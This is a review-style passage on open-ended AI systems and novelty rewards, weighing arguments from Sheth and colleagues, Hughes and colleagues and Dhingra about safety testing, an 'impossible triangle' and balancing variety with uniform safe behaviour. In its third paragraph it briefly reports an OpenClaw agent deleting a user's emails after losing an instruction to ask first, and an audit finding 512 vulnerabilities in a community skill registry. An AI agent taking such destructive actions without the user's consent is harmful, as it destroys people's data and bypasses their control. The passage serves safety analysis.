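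Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which less predictable outputs will always follow. Passing a safety check today therefore doesn't guarantee that later outputs will be safe. They conclude that safety testing has to continue for as long as the system runs.

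The conclusion about testing seems right for systems that keep changing, but meeting the definition doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. A stream of new theorems can be unpredictable and harmless. The definition also requires the outputs to be learnable, so predictions should improve with study. Most models trained with novelty rewards stop learning when training ends, so developers can test the finished version before releasing it. The argument applies more directly to agents that keep collecting skills or rewriting their own instructions.

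Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They offer examples but no proof. In one, the agent system OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of community-made skills. That shows security failing to keep up with rapid growth, which can happen to software with no novelty reward. Another OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, which was a failure of memory.

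Their practical proposals are easier to apply to language models. A designer could limit exploration to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, or cap how much outputs may change from one round to the next. Either would slow the move towards unfamiliar outputs and give people time to retrain the grader, as in the third row of the coverage table. Sheth and colleagues suggest looser limits for art and games than for medicine or robotics. They also acknowledge opposing views, including that open-ended methods can make other models more robust by finding their weaknesses, and that too much caution could delay valuable discoveries.

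Hughes and colleagues see safeguards as necessary for an open-ended system to be useful at all. If its outputs become too complex for people to understand, they are no longer learnable, so the system stops being open-ended for those people. Hughes and colleagues want such systems to explain their discoveries and to bring unexpected, important ones to a person's attention. A novelty reward alone encourages neither, though a designer could require a readable explanation before giving any bonus.

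In Dhingra's framework, the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task, which explains why the two sides can misunderstand each other. Variety is valuable in creative work, but safety requires uniform behaviour, because a model should keep to the same limits however someone words a request. Training for one purpose can therefore damage the other. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says that too little research has examined how to make AI safe without making its output uniform.

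The framework is conceptual and comes with no experiments, but one of Dhingra's examples suggests how to reconcile the two aims. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, every answer should avoid dangerous doses and agree with the medical facts, but answers can suggest different treatments, such as medicines or therapy. A reward could combine a fixed safety check on doses and facts with a novelty bonus only for the range of treatments. The bonus would need a measure that can distinguish a new treatment from a new dose, which rules out most measures based on wording or embedding distance.
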